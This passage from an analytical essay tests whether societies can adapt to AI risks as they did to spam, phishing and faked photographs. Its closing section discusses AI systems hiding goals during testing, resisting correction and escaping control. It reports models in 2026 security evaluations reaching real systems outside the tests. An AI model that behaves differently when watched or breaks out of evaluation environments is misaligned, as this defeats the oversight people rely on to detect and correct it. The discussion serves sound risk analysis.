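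Bernardi and colleagues, who also want deliberate investment, describe adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. They think AI will make this cycle unusually hard to complete because the technology changes quickly and can contribute to harm indirectly.

None of these authors sets out the adaptation argument in full, and most accept only part of it. To get from the history of earlier technologies to the conclusion that AI risks are manageable, the argument needs four premises:

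1. Societies adapted to the earlier technologies.
2. They did so at a tolerable cost.
3. The means by which they adapted still work against AI.
4. AI's harms resemble the earlier ones in pace, size and reversibility.

### Whether societies adapted

The collapses of trust that people predicted in 1869 and 1990 did not happen. People still learn about wars and elections from photographs, and email is still useful even though most of it was spam in some years. Anyone who predicts that AI will make recordings or messages worthless has to explain why it would have an effect that faked photographs and spam did not.

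Harm has not clearly fallen for any of the five technologies, and the losses that Americans report to the FBI rose fivefold between 2020 and 2025. Losses would very probably have been much higher without filters, login checks and police work, but that supports a more modest claim, that societies kept photographs, email and telephones usable while fraud losses continued to grow.

Westling is also only partly right about how adaptation happened. Experiments with edited photographs suggest that public awareness did little to help people spot fakes. Editors and photographers protected readers better, because they risked their jobs and reputations if they published one. He was right that newsrooms did this without major legislation.

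Westling's optimism about deepfakes has fared worse. He cited the outcry over fake celebrity pornography, and Reddit's decision to ban it, as signs that growing awareness might limit the harm. Knowing that an image is fake can keep viewers from being fooled, but it doesn't help the person pictured. The images continued to spread, and six years after his article Congress made publishing them a crime.

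Alarming predictions may also have helped to prevent what they predicted. The fear in 2003 that people would lose confidence in email came shortly before a new law and much better filters. The filters were already improving, so nobody can say how much the alarm contributed. But if such warnings helped societies adapt, past adaptation is a poor reason to ignore new warnings.

### Whether the cost was tolerable

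The cost of fraud looks tolerable as a share of the economy. Americans reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, about 0.07 per cent of an annual output of roughly $30 trillion. Even the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $148 billion, which allows for unreported losses, is about 0.5 per cent. Few people would give up email and telephones to avoid a cost of that size.

The harm is distributed unequally, which an average does not show. People aged 60 and over bore 46 per cent of the reported losses for which the FBI knew the victim's age, and a few of them lost most of their savings. Trafficked workers wrote many of the messages under threat of violence. Better filters in ten years will not return the house deposit an older person loses now, so it matters how long a society takes to adapt, even if it eventually does.

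Kapoor and Narayanan have a good objection to the conclusion that governments should have restricted the technologies instead. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit encryption because criminals could use it to hide their communications. It imposed export controls, proposed a built-in way for the authorities to read private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations reversed most of these measures, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A successful ban would have removed one of the most important defences against fraud.

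Governments had choices besides restricting a technology or leaving victims to bear the loss. American bank customers have had strong protection against theft for decades, and in 2024 Britain extended refunds to people tricked into paying. Phone companies and online platforms still pay little for the fraud they carry. Much of the unequal harm therefore came from rules that governments could have changed earlier, and they could change the equivalent rules for AI before losses grow.

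### Whether the old defences work against AI

The four defences that Narayanan and Kapoor list against phishing have very different records. Training is the weakest. It barely reduced clicks on phishing links in one large workplace trial and increased them in another. Browser warnings tend to appear hours after the first person has been deceived, and a filter that stops most bulk mail may miss personalised emails written by AI.

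Security keys and passkeys are much stronger than training and many filters, because they depend on the web address and not on how convincing the message is. Calling a relative back on a stored number and asking a photographer for the original camera file have the same advantage. All these checks depend on something the criminal doesn't have. Training and many filters depend on noticing that a message looks wrong, so AI makes them less reliable without affecting the other checks.

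The poor results of training do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's case for downstream defences, since an employer could replace training with security keys. But a key can't stop an accounts clerk from paying a false invoice. AI-written messages and cloned voices worsen this kind of deception most, and technology offers the least help against it. Firms can require a second person to approve the payment, and banks can delay it, but a person who lives alone and trusts the caller may have no protection except judgement.

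Many successful defences also relied on chokepoints, such as the few banks willing to serve spammers and Google's hold on the email market. A handful of companies provided some of the most effective distributed defences, which complicates a contrast that Kapoor and Narayanan draw. They prefer distributing defences across society to relying on keeping AI models out of the wrong hands, which they call brittle because one technical breakthrough could defeat the policy.

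They could reply that these chokepoints were downstream, which is where their argument recommends acting. They also want better screening of synthetic biology orders, which would use a chokepoint in the supply of materials. Such measures are valuable because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A criminal can keep using it on a private computer even if its developer regrets releasing it, so a defender has to find some other service that the attack needs.

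Defenders gain from AI too. Kapoor and Narayanan note that programs for finding software flaws surpassed human ability years before language models did. Although anyone could download these programs, defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. In small tests, AI models also did well at detecting phishing emails. The British government is now testing frontier models for its cyber defence, according to its case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

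Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is less optimistic about the balance between attackers and defenders. Alexander Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official there, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can let an AI agent try something that may crash the target, but a hospital that gave an agent the same freedom on its own network could endanger patients.

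### From finding flaws to fixing them

Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the clearest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they could find flaws in important software before criminals had an equally capable model.

Seven months later, Anthropic's public list contained 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the people who maintain the software (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws they knew about. The figures come from a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which also found that the list had gained nearly 12,000 findings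 since September but only 15 fixes.

VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, which makes the result look worse than it is, because most of the findings are unconfirmed candidates. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that the list also omits unannounced fixes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

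Some large software projects are fixing flaws very quickly. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a month (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Smaller projects often rely on a few volunteers, who must first work out which reports are right. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

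AI can speed up the search for software flaws much more than the work of fixing them. After a maintainer writes a fix, each organisation that uses the software still has to install it. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as the places most at risk. Small organisations were also slow to adopt sender authentication and call signing, largely because they lacked money or specialists.

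### Buffers of months and lags of years

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has measured the buffer for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model of similar ability.

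Societies took far longer to build defences against the older technologies.

| Technology | First serious abuse | Defence at scale | Adaptation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in print | 1860s | About 1910 in leading newspapers | At least 40 years |
| Digital photographs | 1982 | By 2003 in leading newsrooms | About 20 years |
| Email spam | 1994 | 2004 to 2005 | About 10 years |
| Bulk phishing | 1994 at AOL; about 2003 at banks | Browser warnings in 2006; measured protection by 2019 | 3 to 25 years, depending on the dates |
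| Internet robocalls | 2003 to 2008 | Not shown in the United States | At least 18 years so far |
| Caller ID spoofing | By 2004 | November 2025 in Italy, for calls from abroad | About 21 years |

Spam took ten years to control, which is 17 to 30 times as long as AISI's estimate of the buffer. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the adaptation argument. An adaptation lag starts with the first serious abuse and includes years when the problem was still small, whereas a buffer ends when a capability becomes widely available. Earlier defenders also had to invent the spam filter and the security key, which later ones can use from the start. And a society can keep adapting after the buffer ends, although people are harmed in the meantime.

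However, defences often took longer to adopt than to invent. Email authentication was well known by 2004, but companies spent most of the next two decades waiting for one another to adopt it. Neither more warning nor a better AI model would have solved that problem.

Adaptation was faster when one organisation had the power to act, as when Visa pressured spammers' banks or Italy made phone companies block spoofed calls from abroad. A buffer of a few months could therefore be useful if somebody has already decided who must act, tested the defence and found the money. It is far too short to do all of that from scratch.

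The best models are also improving quickly enough for buffers to overlap. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts.

Less than eight months later, two OpenAI models broke into a much harder simulated network in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

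AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result shows what the models can do, but not how often they would succeed against a company defending itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

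If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match this performance by the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its earlier measurements don't show whether open models will keep up with the recent jumps. If open models fall further behind, defenders will have more time, but many would need years to replace old equipment.

In September 2026, British officials had not seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software patches. By late November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using cheap open models, among other tools, but exploited no new weaknesses. This supports the claim that familiar defences still work, but it also shows that many organisations had not adopted those defences despite years of advice.

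### Ordinary fraud with AI

The adaptation argument is most convincing for ordinary fraud, because AI mainly makes familiar scams cheaper to run and more persuasive. Criminals make millions of attempts, which gives defenders many examples to learn from. A bank that misses a new trick may be able to block it within days, and a refund can at least restore the victim's money.

Adaptation will probably still be expensive. AI has made personalised phishing cheap enough for criminals to research people who were once not worth the effort. If defences spread as they did before, large companies will get them first, and people with old phones or failing judgement will get them last. Governments will also struggle to measure their progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, finds many documented cases of AI in scams and blackmail but little systematic data on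 how common or severe they are.

### Misuse in which one success is catastrophic

Spam filters improved because users reported the messages that got through, and photographers turned against faking after journalists exposed the worst cases. In both cases people learned from many failures that each did limited damage. A society can't learn this way if the first successful attack kills thousands of people.

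Defences that stop 99.9 per cent of attempts are excellent against spam, because the occasional message that gets through usually wastes a few seconds. The same rate could be far too low if each attempt were a plan to release a dangerous virus. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1 per cent for 10 attempts, 10 per cent for 100 and 63 per cent for 1,000.

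One answer is that such attempts are rare and hard to carry out. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone planning a biological attack also needs materials, special equipment and practical skill, which written instructions don't supply. If each obstacle independently stops 90 per cent of attackers, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. This is a strong reason to invest in downstream defences such as screening DNA orders.

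The protection is sensitive to small changes, though. If AI advice reduced the share of attackers that each obstacle stops from 90 to 70 per cent, 27 attackers in 1,000 would get through instead of one. The obstacles also may not be independent, since a model that helps someone evade order screening might also explain how to use the equipment.

Defenders can partly replace experience with tests. Companies run trials to see whether their models help novices with dangerous biology, and AISI's simulated networks let people study an attack before it happens to a real company. But tests leave things out, as the experiments on fake photographs did. Governments therefore have to decide with incomplete information, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer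 serious harm first.

Some catastrophic risks offer more chances to learn than others. Cyberattacks vary in size, and a company that recovers from a small one can prepare for a larger one. Pandemics offer fewer such chances, but several of the measures that Toner suggests, such as disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment, would also be useful in a natural outbreak, so a government can justify them without knowing how likely an AI-assisted attack is.

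Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will be enough. She writes that she wouldn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil. She prefers adaptation because she expects a permanent ban on dangerous models to fail and to require intrusive surveillance. Her conclusion is weaker than the claim that the risk is manageable, and it fits the history better. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some harms may be permanent if society responds too late.

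### AI systems that deceive or escape control

Spam, robocalls and edited photographs had no aims of their own, but some researchers fear that advanced AI systems could pursue goals their developers did not intend, hide this during testing and resist correction. Toner explicitly excludes this risk from her argument. She writes that people have long experience of criminals using new technologies but have no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

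Narayanan and Kapoor extend their argument to catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent and causes a disaster. They call it the most speculative of the risks they discuss and compare it with an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. Research might likewise show that the risk from AI is zero.

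People who argue that society will adapt to AI also expect ordinary caution to catch a dangerous system early. They argue that no one would give a more important job to a robot that broke traffic laws because it was told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible. If a system did cause trouble, they expect that the defences companies and governments had built against human attackers would help contain it.

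The main weakness in this reasoning is that a system might behave well only while people are testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. A record of good behaviour in minor jobs would then be weak evidence of how the system would behave in a major one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and they note that researchers can examine a model's internal workings, which police can't do with a criminal. How much this helps depends on whether methods for reading those workings improve as fast as the models do.

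Events in 2026 give both sides some support. During security evaluations that summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems outside the tests, according to Martin. They usually got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed login details. Better basic security would have stopped many of these intrusions, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But AISI's hardest test suggests that basic security may not stop the newest models, at least when nobody is monitoring the network.

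Login checks also can't stop an AI agent that already has its owner's permission to use the account. Companies would have to limit what an authorised agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve large payments and keeping records the agent can't alter.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI systems that make important decisions. Regulators could bar such systems from certain roles until they had proved trustworthy, require human approval and independent audits, and protect employees who report problems. If a system still caused harm, a government agency could remove it from its position, much as competition authorities break up harmful business arrangements. These measures are useful while people can detect what a system is doing and switch it off. If people lost that ability, they could no longer remove a harmful system, and nothing in the history of spam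 or faked photographs shows how a society could adapt in that situation.
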